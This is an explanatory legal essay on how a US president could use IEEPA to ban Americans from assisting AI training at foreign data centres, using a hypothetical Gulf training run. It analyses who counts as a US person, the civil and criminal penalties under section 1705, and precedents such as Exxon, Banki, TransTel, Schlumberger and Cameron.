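# US bans on Americans assisting AI training abroad, and the personal liability they carry

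## Why the law would target people and not the foreign site

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is a 1977 US law that lets a president restrict economic dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. Most modern US sanctions are based on it. Presidents have used it to freeze the assets of foreign governments and armed groups, and to forbid Americans anywhere in the world from taking part in certain kinds of foreign business. Such a ban could in principle cover training artificial intelligence (AI) models abroad. Its effect would depend on who does the work at a foreign data centre and which of those people US law treats as American.

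Suppose a US president learns that a developer is training a powerful model at a data centre in the Gulf, and the president wants the training run stopped within a week. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and it often takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. One Emirati company owns the data centre and another operates it, and neither takes instructions from the US government.

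The situation is invented, but its setting resembles real plans. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building a 5-gigawatt AI campus with American partners, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42, the Emirati AI firm leading the project, answers to Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and brother of its president. The campus's first cluster, Stargate UAE, had no working capacity when the research group Epoch AI last updated its directory entry on November 18, 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects 200 megawatts by December 2026, enough to power the equivalent of about 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

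Several tools look more direct than a ban on people. The president could cut off the supply of chips through export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs under a separate statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). But that would not stop chips already installed from running, and the controls on the UAE are now looser. BIS announced in July 2026 that it would upgrade the country's status (*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reported that the Emirati government and approved companies no longer need licences for advanced processors.

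The president could also freeze the operator's assets in the United States. The threat might be persuasive, since the UAE agreed to invest in American data centres as part of its chip deal, but a freeze would not shut down computers in Abu Dhabi. A diplomatic appeal to Sheikh Tahnoun might work faster than any of these measures, but he could refuse.

What remains is to forbid the Americans involved to carry on.

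### From declaration to licence

The power to impose such a ban comes from section 1702 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential authorities*. A president may "prevent or prohibit" a long list of dealings in property in which a "foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". The dealings must be by a person, or involve property, "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States".

The requirement of a foreign interest is easy to meet in the Gulf case, because an Emirati company owns the servers and Treasury rules commonly define property broadly enough to include contracts and services. Jurisdiction is the harder condition. The building and machines are in the UAE and owned by Emiratis, so the president can reach only the people involved. An American engineer who logs in to those machines is subject to US jurisdiction even though the machines are not. US courts also presume that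 a statute applies only within the country unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise.

A ban would start with a declaration of emergency. The president has to identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The U.S. Code requires a new declaration for a new threat, so the president could not rely on the emergency over Iran. The president must immediately send the proclamation to Congress and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The U.S. Code's *Consultation and reports* also requires the president to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and to explain in a report why the threat is extraordinary and why the chosen measures are necessary.

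None of this requires Congress to vote first, and a determined White House could probably finish the paperwork in a day or two. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution. An emergency also lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

Congress meant these conditions to constrain presidents. It passed IEEPA to rein in the Trading with the Enemy Act, a 1917 law that presidents had come to use in peacetime, and the House committee behind the new statute wrote that emergencies are "by their nature rare and brief". But Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, counted 69 emergencies declared under the statute by January 2024, of which 39 were still running. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Congress did not try to terminate an emergency declared under the statute until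 2023.

The next step is the order itself, normally an executive order that describes the forbidden conduct. It can take effect before any agency has written detailed rules, because the Act makes it unlawful to violate an "order" as well as a regulation. Wilful violators risk up to 20 years in prison. The president may also demand records and sworn reports about the transactions. In the Gulf case, it might be sensible to start with those demands, since the White House may not know which Americans work on the training run.

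The president's power under IEEPA has limits. The Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the Act does not authorise tariffs, which invalidated two sets of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). A ban on assistance looks safer than a tariff, because the Act's list of powers includes "prohibit" but does not mention duties or taxes. The Act also bars the president from using it to regulate personal communications that transfer nothing of value, most exports of "information or informational materials", or transactions that ordinarily go with travel. Engineers deal largely in advice and files, so a badly drafted order could conflict with the first two exceptions.

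The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which writes and enforces most IEEPA sanctions, usually follows with detailed rules that define terms, list exemptions and set record-keeping requirements for companies. Such rules can take a long time. President Biden declared an emergency over American investment in sensitive foreign technologies on August 9, 2023, but the restrictions depended on a final rule, Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), which came out fifteen months later. A president with only a week to act would have to write the prohibition into the order and leave OFAC to fill in the details.

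OFAC could also issue licences, which permit things the order forbids. A general licence covers everyone who fits its terms, so OFAC could use one to give American staff at the Gulf site a few days to save their work and hand over safety systems. A specific licence goes to a named applicant and could let an individual engineer stay.

Americans who obeyed such an order might well break their contracts with the Emirati operator. Under IEEPA, compliance discharges the obligation, and nobody who acts in good faith under an order is liable for it "in any court". That protection is solid in the United States, but an Emirati judge has no duty to honour it, which might matter more to an engineer who lives in Abu Dhabi.

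### Who counts as a US person

IEEPA itself does not define an American. It authorises the president to issue definitions, and the Treasury has settled on a standard one. In the Iran sanctions rules it appears as Code of Federal Regulations' *United States person; U.S. person*. A US person is any of the following:

- a US citizen;
- a permanent resident, that is, a holder of a green card;
- an entity organised under the laws of the United States or of any jurisdiction within it, including the entity's foreign branches;
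- any person in the United States.

The Treasury uses the same words for Venezuela, in a section of the Code of Federal Regulations with the same title. Location matters only for the last group. The Iran rules make this explicit for the other groups, since *Prohibited trade-related transactions with Iran; goods, technology, or services* applies its ban to US persons "wherever located".

A foreign person is anyone who is not a US person. A company's status usually depends on where it is incorporated, regardless of who owns its shares. The table applies both definitions to three individuals and two businesses that might plausibly work on the Gulf run. It classifies one of the individuals both before and after a move abroad.

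| Who | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen living in Abu Dhabi | US person | Citizenship counts anywhere |
| Green-card holder living in Abu Dhabi | US person | Permanent residence counts anywhere while it lasts |
| Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco | US person | Physically in the United States |
| The same engineer after moving to Dubai | Foreign person | Neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, and no longer in the country |
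| Dubai branch of a US company | US person | A branch is legally part of the company |
| Emirati subsidiary of the same US company | Foreign person | A separate company under Emirati law |

The engineer's case shows that some people could stop being US persons just by moving abroad. Others become US persons just by visiting, so an Emirati manager who flies to California for a conference is one until the flight home. A ban that relied on visa holders would therefore weaken as they moved abroad, whereas citizens and green-card holders cannot escape it by moving.

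Companies have a similar choice. A US cloud company that runs its Gulf business through a branch is bound there as it is at home. If it sets up an Emirati subsidiary instead, the subsidiary is a foreign person, but the parent and the subsidiary's American directors and engineers remain US persons. A few sanctions programmes, including the one for Iran, bind foreign subsidiaries of US companies directly, and a president could try to copy them.

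### Who does what during a training run

An offshore AI site is a data centre outside the United States where companies train AI models. It rarely belongs to a single firm.

The model developer writes the training code, chooses the data and decides when to start or stop the run. It usually also holds the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or continue its training. The cloud operator keeps the servers working together through the control plane, the software that allocates computers, schedules jobs and manages access. This software is often run from another country. The building owner provides the halls, electricity and cooling. The chip supplier delivers the processors, and often the software updates and technical support that keep a large cluster stable. Local staff replace failed parts and handle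 problems that nobody can fix remotely.

At Stargate UAE, these roles fall on both sides of the legal line. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reports that Khazna Data Centres, a G42 company, is developing the site. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* reports, based on G42's own account, that G42 pays for the buildings, while the US companies OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the data centre. Nvidia supplies the computing systems and Cisco the networking, Converge Digest reported. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips, with OpenAI as their user.

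A president who wanted to halt a training run there would have a fairly easy start because the planned operators are American companies. The order would bind OpenAI and Oracle themselves, their staff in the United States and their American staff in the Gulf. If either company worked through an Emirati subsidiary, the order's reach would be easier to dispute. The Monday problem is harder because an Emirati company operates the site. An order would bind only the Americans scattered through the project, perhaps a few senior engineers, a supplier's support team or a developer's office in San Francisco.

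A ban on what US persons do depends less on location than most other controls do. Reuters reported that after Iranian missiles and drones hit Gulf states in 2026, Emirati officials began to redesign the campus as a network of sites across the country, parts of it possibly underground. An order that bars US persons from a named activity would apply at every site without amendment.

### What is already in force

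As of early December 2026, no published IEEPA order appears to impose a general ban on US persons assisting AI training abroad. Existing embargoes prohibit some of this assistance. An American who trained a model for an Iranian laboratory would very probably violate the Iran rules, which restrict services as well as goods. The UAE is under no such embargo.

The closest recent measure regulates chips. On November 16, 2026, BIS issued a rule on AI chips in foreign data centres, under ECRA and without the usual notice and comment. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes its aim as closing a route by which Chinese and other restricted companies could train models on American chips in third countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that data centres serving such companies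 must now identify their end users. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need new licences because of the risk of diversion. The UAE is not on that list, and an Emirati company that trained its own model on lawfully bought chips would seem to fall outside the rule's main purpose, however many Americans it employed.

The Treasury's 2024 rule rests on IEEPA and binds US persons, but it governs their investments, not an engineer's salaried work. An executive order of June 2, 2026 deals with frontier models directly. It sets up a voluntary framework (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026), under which companies would give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). A developer could decline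 without breaking a ban, and the assessment would come after the training run was over.

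## What an individual risks under section 1705

An American engineer who kept working at the Gulf site after such an order would risk a fine and possibly prison. Both penalties come from section 1705 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the part of IEEPA that defines unlawful acts and sets the penalties for them. The consequences for an individual would depend heavily on how OFAC and the courts apply the section.

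### What the section forbids

Subsection (a) makes it unlawful for "a person" to "violate, attempt to violate, conspire to violate, or cause ..." any order, licence, regulation or prohibition under the Act. An American engineer who restarts a failed training job violates the order directly. An engineer who tries to restart it but finds that the password no longer works has attempted a violation. An executive and a site manager who agree to disguise the job as something else have conspired. A manager who passes the job to an American support team without telling them its purpose has caused a violation, which the team may have committed unknowingly.

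Subsection (b) allows a civil penalty against anyone who commits one of these acts. It does not mention intent, so OFAC can fine people who broke the order by mistake. Subsection (c) sets criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1,000,000 for a person who "willfully" commits, attempts or conspires to commit an unlawful act, or who "aids or abets" one. Only subsection (c) mentions aiding and abetting, which could matter to people indirectly involved in a training run, such as a recruiter who knowingly finds replacements for the Americans who left.

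Congress wrote most of this language in 2007. The older text punished wilful violators and separately named "any officer, director, or agent of any corporation who knowingly participates" in a violation. The 2007 amendment dropped that clause. The general word "person" now covers executives, and the new verbs reach many ways a manager might take part without doing the work personally. Dropping the clause may have helped executives, since knowing participation is arguably easier to prove than wilfulness. But the amendment also raised the maximum criminal fine from $50,000 to $1,000,000.

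In April 2024, Congress extended the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten. Prosecutors now have ten years from the latest date of the violation to bring an indictment. OFAC has the same time to start a civil case, which it can do by sending a pre-penalty notice, its formal warning of a proposed fine. Ten years is longer than two full presidential terms, so an engineer who ignored the order because the current White House seemed unlikely to enforce it could still face a case under a later administration.

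### How OFAC calculates a fine

The maximum civil penalty is the greater of a fixed sum and twice the value of the transaction. The statute sets the fixed sum at $250,000, but a separate law requires agencies to raise such figures for inflation every year. OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) raised it from $368,136 to $377,700.

The maximum civil penalty did not rise in 2026. The inflation law bases each increase on the consumer price index for the previous October, and the government shutdown prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing that figure for October 2025. In the White House budget office's memorandum M-26-11, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, Vought (2026) concluded that the law provides no alternative method and told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists OFAC's sanctions penalties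 among those affected.

OFAC's enforcement guidelines, an appendix to eCFR's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (1997), explain how the office sets a fine within the maximum. The office starts with a base penalty, which depends on whether the case is "egregious" and whether the violator reported it voluntarily. The table applies the four combinations to an engineer whose services are worth $30,000 a month, an executive who approves a $50 million contract, and a cloud operator with a $200 million lease. The table counts one month's work, the contract and the lease as one transaction each.

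| Type of case | Base penalty | Engineer ($30,000) | Executive ($50 million) | Cloud operator ($200 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, self-disclosed | Half the transaction value, up to $188,850 | $15,000 | $188,850 | $188,850 |
| Not egregious, not self-disclosed | Amount from a fixed schedule, up to $377,700 | $50,000 | $377,700 | $377,700 |
| Egregious, self-disclosed | Half the legal maximum | $188,850 | $50 million | $200 million |
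| Egregious, not self-disclosed | The legal maximum | $377,700 | $100 million | $400 million |

The schedule sets base penalties by bands of transaction value. Any transaction worth at least $25,000 but less than $50,000 has a base penalty of $50,000, so the engineer's fine can exceed the month's pay even in an ordinary case.

If a violation was not voluntarily disclosed to OFAC, a finding that the case is egregious multiplies the base penalty by about 265 for the executive and by less than eight for the engineer. OFAC's director or deputy director makes that finding, with particular emphasis on whether the person acted wilfully or recklessly and knew about the conduct. Someone who read the order and carried on would be a strong candidate. An honest mistake on the first day might be treated more leniently, because the guidelines also consider how soon after a new prohibition the violation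 happened.

OFAC then adjusts the base penalty. It generally takes off up to 25 percent for a first violation, which could reduce the engineer's $50,000 to $37,500. For someone who cooperates substantially but did not self-disclose, it generally takes off between 25 and 40 percent. It also considers a violator's size and finances. Few executives could pay $100 million, so OFAC would probably seek most of the money from the company.

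Self-disclosure could set the Americans on a project against each other. OFAC gives credit for it only if the disclosure arrives before, or at the same time as, a government agency discovers the violation or a substantially similar one. Once one engineer had reported the training run, colleagues who came forward a week later might get credit only for cooperating. A company gets no self-disclosure credit when an employee reports without senior management's permission. Disclosing is also risky because OFAC can refer a case to prosecutors.

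Fines are also slow. Exxon Mobil signed contracts with a Russian oil company in May 2014, OFAC sent a subpoena that July, and the $2 million penalty came in 2017. After a similar delay, the training run in the Gulf case would be long over. OFAC can act faster by ordering a person to cease and desist, without first imposing a fine. But if the engineer ignored that order as well, the president would again be relying on the threat of later punishment.

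### What is an engineer's work worth?

The $30,000 in the table is a guess at how OFAC would value the engineer's transaction, because an employee's contribution to a training run, unlike a contract, has no obvious price.

For exports of services, the guidelines generally use the services' value in the United States, as shown by invoices or similar documents, but a salaried engineer sends no invoices. When the value can't be determined otherwise, OFAC may consider the market value of the services, the benefit to the violator or the benefit to the "sanctioned party". The first two might be close to a salary, but the third could be much higher. If OFAC decided that an engineer had rescued a training run worth $10 million to the developer, the maximum penalty would be twice that, or $20 million. The engineer could reply that dozens of other people contributed, and that an order against an activity,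 unlike an asset freeze, might not have a sanctioned party.

A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Banki* (Chin 2011) that transferring money to Iran for someone else is a "service" even without a fee. It saw no principled reason to ban paid consulting for an Iranian company while allowing the same advice for free. An unpaid adviser to the Gulf run could therefore be covered by a ban on services, and there would be no salary from which to calculate a fine.

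The penalty also depends on how OFAC counts transactions. It could treat six months of work as six transactions of $30,000, with a combined maximum of $2,266,200, or as one transaction of $180,000, with a maximum of $377,700. The count also matters for the cloud operator if it receives its rent in instalments. If OFAC counted sixty equal monthly payments separately, the base penalty in a non-egregious case that the operator had not disclosed would rise from $377,700 to about $22.7 million.

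### When a violation becomes a crime

The statute requires wilfulness for a prison sentence, but it does not repeat "willfully" before "aids or abets". Courts ordinarily require that a person who aids or abets a crime intended to help it succeed. In sanctions cases, courts generally take wilfulness to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. Prosecutors do not usually have to prove that the defendant knew which regulation the conduct broke.

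If an engineer logs in to the cluster the day after the employer's lawyers email the order to all American staff, the violation looks wilful. Using an Emirati colleague's account makes it look worse, because concealment suggests the engineer knew the work was forbidden. An engineer who carried on because the same lawyers had mistakenly advised that maintenance was allowed would have a much stronger defence to a criminal charge, though OFAC could still impose a civil penalty. Recklessness, such as deleting the lawyers' email unread, makes a civil fine more severe but would not by itself meet the usual test for criminal liability.

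A president could make the threat more credible with little effort by having a notice delivered personally to each American on the project, which would make it hard for any of them to claim ignorance later. The notice would add less to the threat against people whose tasks the order did not clearly cover.

### When the order is unclear

An order written in a hurry may well be unclear, and that can give defendants a way out.

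In civil cases the main defence is lack of fair notice. In April 2014 the Treasury sanctioned Igor Sechin, the head of the Russian oil company Rosneft, but not Rosneft itself. The next month Sechin signed eight contracts with Exxon on Rosneft's behalf. OFAC fined Exxon $2 million, arguing that Sechin's signature was a forbidden service. Boyle (2019), in *Exxon Mobil Corporation et al v. Mnuchin et al*, cancelled the penalty because it violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

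The test was whether a company acting in good faith could have identified OFAC's standard with "ascertainable certainty" from the rules and public statements. Judge Boyle accepted that signing a contract could be a service, but the rules did not explain when the other party "receives" it. White House statements supported both readings. OFAC had warned in 2013 against contracts signed by sanctioned Burmese ministers, but under its own regulations similar wording might mean different things in different programmes, so the Burma guidance did not give Exxon notice about Russia. Exxon had never asked OFAC what the rules meant. Boyle called that risky and "perhaps imprudent" and counted it against the company, but did not consider it decisive.

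Americans accused of violating a new ban on "assisting" AI training could make the same argument. It might be unclear whether the word covered someone who repaired the cooling system or fixed a bug in software that the cluster shared with other customers. On Boyle's reasoning, OFAC could not assume that its guidance on Iran or Russia filled the gap. OFAC could publish answers to likely questions on the first day, which would weaken the defence for anyone who worked after that. An engineer who kept the training job itself running would also have trouble arguing that the order was unclear. Boyle's decision is a limited precedent too because, as an analysis on JD Supra points out, it does not bind courts outside the district and rests on unusual facts.

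Criminal defendants can also invoke the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the accused's favour. Mahmoud Reza Banki, an Iranian-born US citizen, received about $3.4 million from his family in Iran through a hawala, an informal network of brokers who match payments in different countries so that money need not cross a border. Prosecutors argued that he had helped to send money to Iran. In 2010 a jury convicted him of aiding and abetting violations of the Iran rules, and of other offences. The judge sentenced him to 30 months in prison, below the recommended range of 63 to 78 months.

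The appeal depended partly on a regulation that allowed US banks to process certain transfers and gave family remittances as an example of a transaction "not prohibited". The government argued that only banks and securities dealers could handle such remittances. Banki argued that the remittances themselves were legal. The court found the regulation at least ambiguous, resolved the ambiguity in Banki's favor under the rule of lenity, and ordered a new trial on the Iran charges in an opinion it amended in February 2012. It upheld his convictions for making false statements to OFAC. An engineer who received a subpoena about the Gulf run might do better to answer truthfully than to rely on the order's ambiguity.

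The rule of lenity may not help much against a fine. The law firm Sheppard Mullin noted that most OFAC enforcement is not criminal, although it thought the ruling might embolden companies to argue for their own readings of the rules. An engineer whose work is a borderline case under the ban might therefore be fairly safe from prison but still have to contest a fine from OFAC.

### Foreign companies that cause a violation

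So far the risk has fallen on Americans, but section 1705 applies to "a person", not only US persons, and OFAC has used its "cause a violation" wording against foreign companies.

CSE TransTel, a Singapore subsidiary of CSE Global, had contracts to install telecommunications equipment for Iranian energy projects. In April 2012 the companies promised their Singapore bank in writing that TransTel would not route Iran-related transactions through the bank. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for July 27, 2017* (2017), TransTel broke that promise between June 2012 and March 2013 by sending 104 dollar transfers, worth $11,111,812, to suppliers on the projects. The transfers passed through the United States, and none included a reference to Iran.

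OFAC alleged that TransTel had caused at least six financial institutions to export financial services to Iran without authorisation. OFAC considered the case egregious, and the companies had not reported the conduct themselves. They settled for $12,027,066, just under a third of the $38,181,161 maximum. That maximum was more than three times the money transferred because OFAC added up the limits for all 104 payments.

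*OFAC Breaks New Ground By Penalizing Non-U.S. Companies* (Karp, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2017) presented OFAC's settlement with CSE Global and CSE TransTel as a new step. According to a note to *OFAC civil penalty web post CSE Global Limited and CSE TransTel*, the enforcement notice was the first in which OFAC openly gave "causing" as its basis for penalising foreigners outside its jurisdiction.

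An Emirati operator could similarly ask an American supplier for remote help with a hospital's computers when the help was really for the banned training run. The supplier would violate the order without knowing it, and the operator would have caused the violation. The theory fits less well if the operator just keeps employing an American who knows about the order and chooses to stay, which "conspire" might describe better.

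It is uncertain whether a court would accept either claim. OFAC settled with the Singapore companies, so no judge tested the theory, and the *Settlement Agreement* was neither a final finding of a violation nor an admission of one. The commentary *Did OFAC Have the Authority to Penalize TransTel?* describes OFAC's reading of its jurisdiction as "increasingly broad". TransTel's payments passed through American banks, so an Emirati company that paid its American engineers in dirhams for work done entirely in Abu Dhabi would have a stronger objection. It might still prefer to settle if it needed dollars or American chips for its next data centre.

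## The Iran ban on approving and facilitating, 1995 to today

TransTel involved American banks in Iranian business without telling them. OFAC has an easier case against an American manager who knowingly approves a foreign colleague's Iranian deal, because the Iran sanctions forbid the approval itself. This ban on approving or helping with other people's transactions is the closest existing model for an order against Americans who assist AI training abroad.

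The ban began with an oil contract in early March 1995, when the American company Conoco agreed, through a foreign affiliate, to develop two offshore Iranian fields. The affiliate was not a US person, so a ban on Americans' own contracts might not have covered the deal. Within days President Bill Clinton declared a new emergency over Iran. *Prohibiting Certain Transactions With Respect to the Development of Iranian Petroleum Resources* (Clinton, 1995) forbade Americans to manage or finance Iranian oil projects, or to approve such contracts for companies they owned or controlled. Conoco withdrew, and the French company Total took over the project that summer.

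Two months later, a second order, Clinton's *Prohibiting Certain Transactions With Respect to Iran* (1995), cut off most trade and widened the ban on approvals to cover that trade. Clinton (1997) rewrote the ban in a third order with the same title. The table shows how the ban grew.

| Date of order | What Americans could not do | Whose deals | Which deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 15, 1995 | Approve | Companies that Americans own or control | Managing or financing Iranian oil development |
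| May 6, 1995 | Approve or facilitate | Foreign companies that Americans own or control | Any deal the American could not do directly |
| August 19, 1997 | Approve, finance, facilitate or guarantee | Any foreign person | Any deal that would be illegal for a US person or inside the United States |

The 1997 change matters most for the Gulf case because, under the earlier wording, an American working for an independent Emirati company could have approved its Iranian deals without breaking this particular ban.

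### A ban that depends on another ban

Section 560.208 of eCFR's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012) keeps the 1997 wording almost unchanged. It applies to US persons anywhere in the world, but not to the foreign company that makes the deal.

Approving means giving permission, for example by signing off on a contract or a purchase. Financing means supplying money or credit, and guaranteeing means promising to pay or perform if the foreign company fails to. Facilitating is the catch-all term, and the Iran rules give examples of it but don't define it.

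An American may not approve or facilitate a foreign company's deal if the Iran rules would prohibit a US person from making the same deal. For example, no American may approve a Dubai company's sale of servers to Tehran, because that sale would be an illegal export if a US person made it. The company's American manager can sign off on a sale of servers to Riyadh, which would be lawful for a US person. US persons may sell many foods to Iran under a general licence, so an American should also be free to help a foreign company do so on the same terms.

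The ban on helping therefore grows or shrinks with the rules on what Americans may do themselves. On August 24, 2026, OFAC indefinitely suspended several general licences, including one for personal remittances to and from Iran, according to OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026). An American who helps a foreign company send such a remittance now probably violates section 560.208, which OFAC did not need to amend.

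A facilitation ban like section 560.208 has no effect unless another rule forbids US persons to do the facilitated act themselves. Lawyers call that rule a primary prohibition. If a president copied section 560.208 into an order about the Gulf training run and added nothing else, Americans could still approve and finance the run, because US persons can lawfully train models in the UAE today. The order would also have to forbid US persons to carry out the training themselves. The Iran rules contain several primary prohibitions, including bans on supplying services to Iran and on new investment there.

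The ban on providing services to Iran might be enough on its own to make an engineer liable. OFAC applies it to work that a US person does abroad if someone in Iran receives the benefit. An American in Abu Dhabi who debugged code for an Iranian laboratory would violate it directly, and OFAC would not have to show that the work had facilitated anyone else's deal. The ban on approving or facilitating other people's deals matters more for Americans who are one step away, such as an executive who approves an Emirati company's contract with the laboratory.

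A president who wanted a similar ban could copy wording from existing embargoes. TURBOFAC, a research database on US sanctions, lists facilitation bans in all the IEEPA embargoes in force in April 2024, including those on North Korea, Syria and Crimea. The North Korean and Syrian versions appear narrower than the Iranian one.

### Changing the rules so that others can proceed

On May 19, 1995, less than two weeks after Clinton's trade ban, OFAC (1995) told US persons not to change their policies or procedures to let an American-controlled foreign company make deals forbidden to Americans. OFAC was trying to prevent American managers who could not approve a deal from rewriting company procedures so that their approval was no longer needed.

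Section 560.417 of the Iran rules now sets out the facilitation ban in more detail. A US parent violates it by dropping an approval requirement so that a foreign affiliate can take on a particular Iranian contract on its own, or by changing an affiliate's procedures for the specific purpose of facilitating prohibited business. A US person also may not pass a foreign company an Iranian purchase order or request for bids that the US person could not answer directly.

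Suppose a US cloud company has to approve any job at its Emirati subsidiary that uses more than 10,000 chips, and a customer there wants 15,000 for a training run. Under a ban worded like the Iran one, the company could not approve the job, raise the threshold to 20,000 chips to let it through, or forward the request to an Emirati competitor. The subsidiary could accept the job only if it already had the authority to do so.

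This favours companies that made their subsidiaries independent before a ban. The section covers only changes that US persons make, which leaves a gap that matters in the Gulf case. If Emiratis own the operator, its Emirati directors could take a decision away from an American manager.

### Where help begins

Many people do useful but minor work around a training run. The best official guidance on such work comes from a section of OFAC's Sudan regulations that was repealed in 2018, which TURBOFAC's *Facilitation by a United States person* reproduces. The section barred any unlicensed action by a US person that "assists or supports" trade with Sudan by anyone, but it allowed activity of a "purely clerical or reporting nature" that did not further the trade. For example, an American could report on the results of a subsidiary's Sudanese business but could not finance or insure it.

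TURBOFAC cites a law article in which OFAC's chief counsel describes this as the office's view of facilitation across its programmes. But the Exxon case showed that guidance for one programme may not carry over to another, so neither OFAC nor an engineer could fully rely on the Sudan rule in a new programme about AI.

If the same line applied at the Gulf site, an American accountant who added the data centre's revenue to a parent company's annual report would probably be safe, but an American who reserved time on the cluster for the run would not. Monitoring is harder to classify. A weekly note to head office on the run's progress looks like reporting, but if the note leads the developer to restart from an earlier saved copy of the model, it has arguably furthered the training.

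Lawyers have clearer guidance. OFAC's FAQ 497 allows US persons to advise certain foreign companies on whether a deal is legal under US sanctions, even if no American could take part in it. They may not give this help to anyone on OFAC's main sanctions list. They also may not vote on the deal as board members or sign its documents. An American lawyer could therefore tell an Emirati operator that a ban did not bind it, but an American director could not then vote to continue the training run.

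According to TURBOFAC, even an informal discussion without a vote or signature can be facilitation if it amounts to business planning and a prohibited deal follows.

OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations* (2026) announced in September that an unnamed US permanent resident would pay $1,427,230, partly for advising a leading Iranian software company. The blog post Mr. Sanctions' *September 10, 2026* (2026) describes the case in more detail. The individual had co-founded the company in Iran in 1987. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the individual joined 19 virtual meetings with senior staff of the company and a related holding company, on subjects from sales to overall strategy, and drafted some of the agendas. OFAC treated the meetings as management consulting, a service that the Iran rules forbid directly, so it did not need to rely on the facilitation ban.

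OFAC counted each meeting as a separate violation, along with 16 dividend payments into US bank accounts and four property purchases in Iran. It considered the case egregious, so the base penalty was $377,700 for each of the 39 violations, or $14,730,300 in total. The individual settled for about a tenth of that. If OFAC counted the same way at the Gulf site, an engineer who joined a daily call about the training run could add $377,700 to the maximum penalty with each call.

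### Signing off from Texas

The best-known facilitation case arose from how Schlumberger, an oilfield services group with its parent company in Curaçao, handled orders for drilling tools. Schlumberger managed its Drilling & Measurements business from the United States, while foreign subsidiaries served the customers in Iran and Sudan. But requests from oilfields anywhere in the world for new tools, or for permission to make certain purchases, needed the approval of the unit's global asset manager, who was a US person.

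The U.S. Department of Justice's *Schlumberger Oilfield Holdings Ltd. Agrees to Plead Guilty* describes how, between early 2004 and June 2010, employees abroad sent the manager requests for Iran and Sudan and disguised where the requests came from. In emails they called Iran "Northern Gulf" and Sudan "Southern Egypt". In the ordering system they replaced the countries' codes with the code for a warehouse in Jebel Ali, a port in Dubai. Headquarters staff also made business decisions about operations in both countries.

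Prosecutors also treated technical support given from the United States as an illegal service. When a drilling tool failed, local staff entered the fault in a computer system, which usually sent difficult queries to experts at the centre that had made the tool. Some of the people who answered queries from Iran and Sudan worked in the United States. A chip supplier could make the same mistake if its software sent a fault report from a banned training run to whichever engineer knew the hardware best.

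The company that pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate IEEPA was a British Virgin Islands subsidiary, according to Akin Gump's *BVI Holding Company Agrees to Guilty Plea* (2015). Prosecutors could charge it because of what its staff had done in Texas. Some of those staff were foreigners who counted as US persons only because they lived in the United States.

A federal judge accepted the plea on April 30, 2015 (U.S. Department of Justice, 2015). The company had to pay $232,708,356, made up of a $155,138,904 fine and a $77,569,452 forfeiture. The fine was the largest criminal fine in an IEEPA prosecution up to then. The company also accepted three years of probation. The single charge named the company, not the manager who had approved the requests.

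Less than a year after the sentence, Schlumberger bought another company with the same weakness, Cameron International, a Houston supplier to the oil and gas industry. Cameron's Romanian subsidiary sold equipment for an offshore platform in the Russian Arctic that belonged to a subsidiary of the oil company Gazprom Neft. The Russia sanctions barred US persons from providing goods, services or technology for such a project. The Romanian subsidiary was not a US person, but Cameron's procedures required certain Americans to approve its contracts that exceeded set values or departed from standard terms.

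OFAC (2021) found that four American managers had approved five of these contracts between July 2015 and November 2016. They were a division president, two vice presidents of finance and a senior manager. Three of the five approvals came after Schlumberger had taken over. The managers also approved forms that let the Romanian subsidiary start work on one contract before signing it. In total, the subsidiary made 111 shipments to the platform.

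Cameron used a form to check its Russian deals for sanctions problems, but the form included no warning that an American's part in a foreign subsidiary's contract might itself be illegal. Cameron settled for $1,423,766, about 6 percent of the legal maximum of $22,373,786. OFAC considered the case non-egregious but gave no discount from the base penalty. The company paid the settlement, and OFAC did not name the managers.

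The Russian directive did not mention approving or facilitating, but OFAC decided that approving a contract was a service to the Arctic project, and warned that this applied even to managers outside the United States. If that is right, a president could restrict American executives in Abu Dhabi by banning services to a training run, without using any of the four verbs. But Cameron settled, so no judge ruled on the theory, and Exxon's victory over OFAC shows that it is risky to rely on the word "services" without explaining it. An order that explicitly banned approval would be safer in court.

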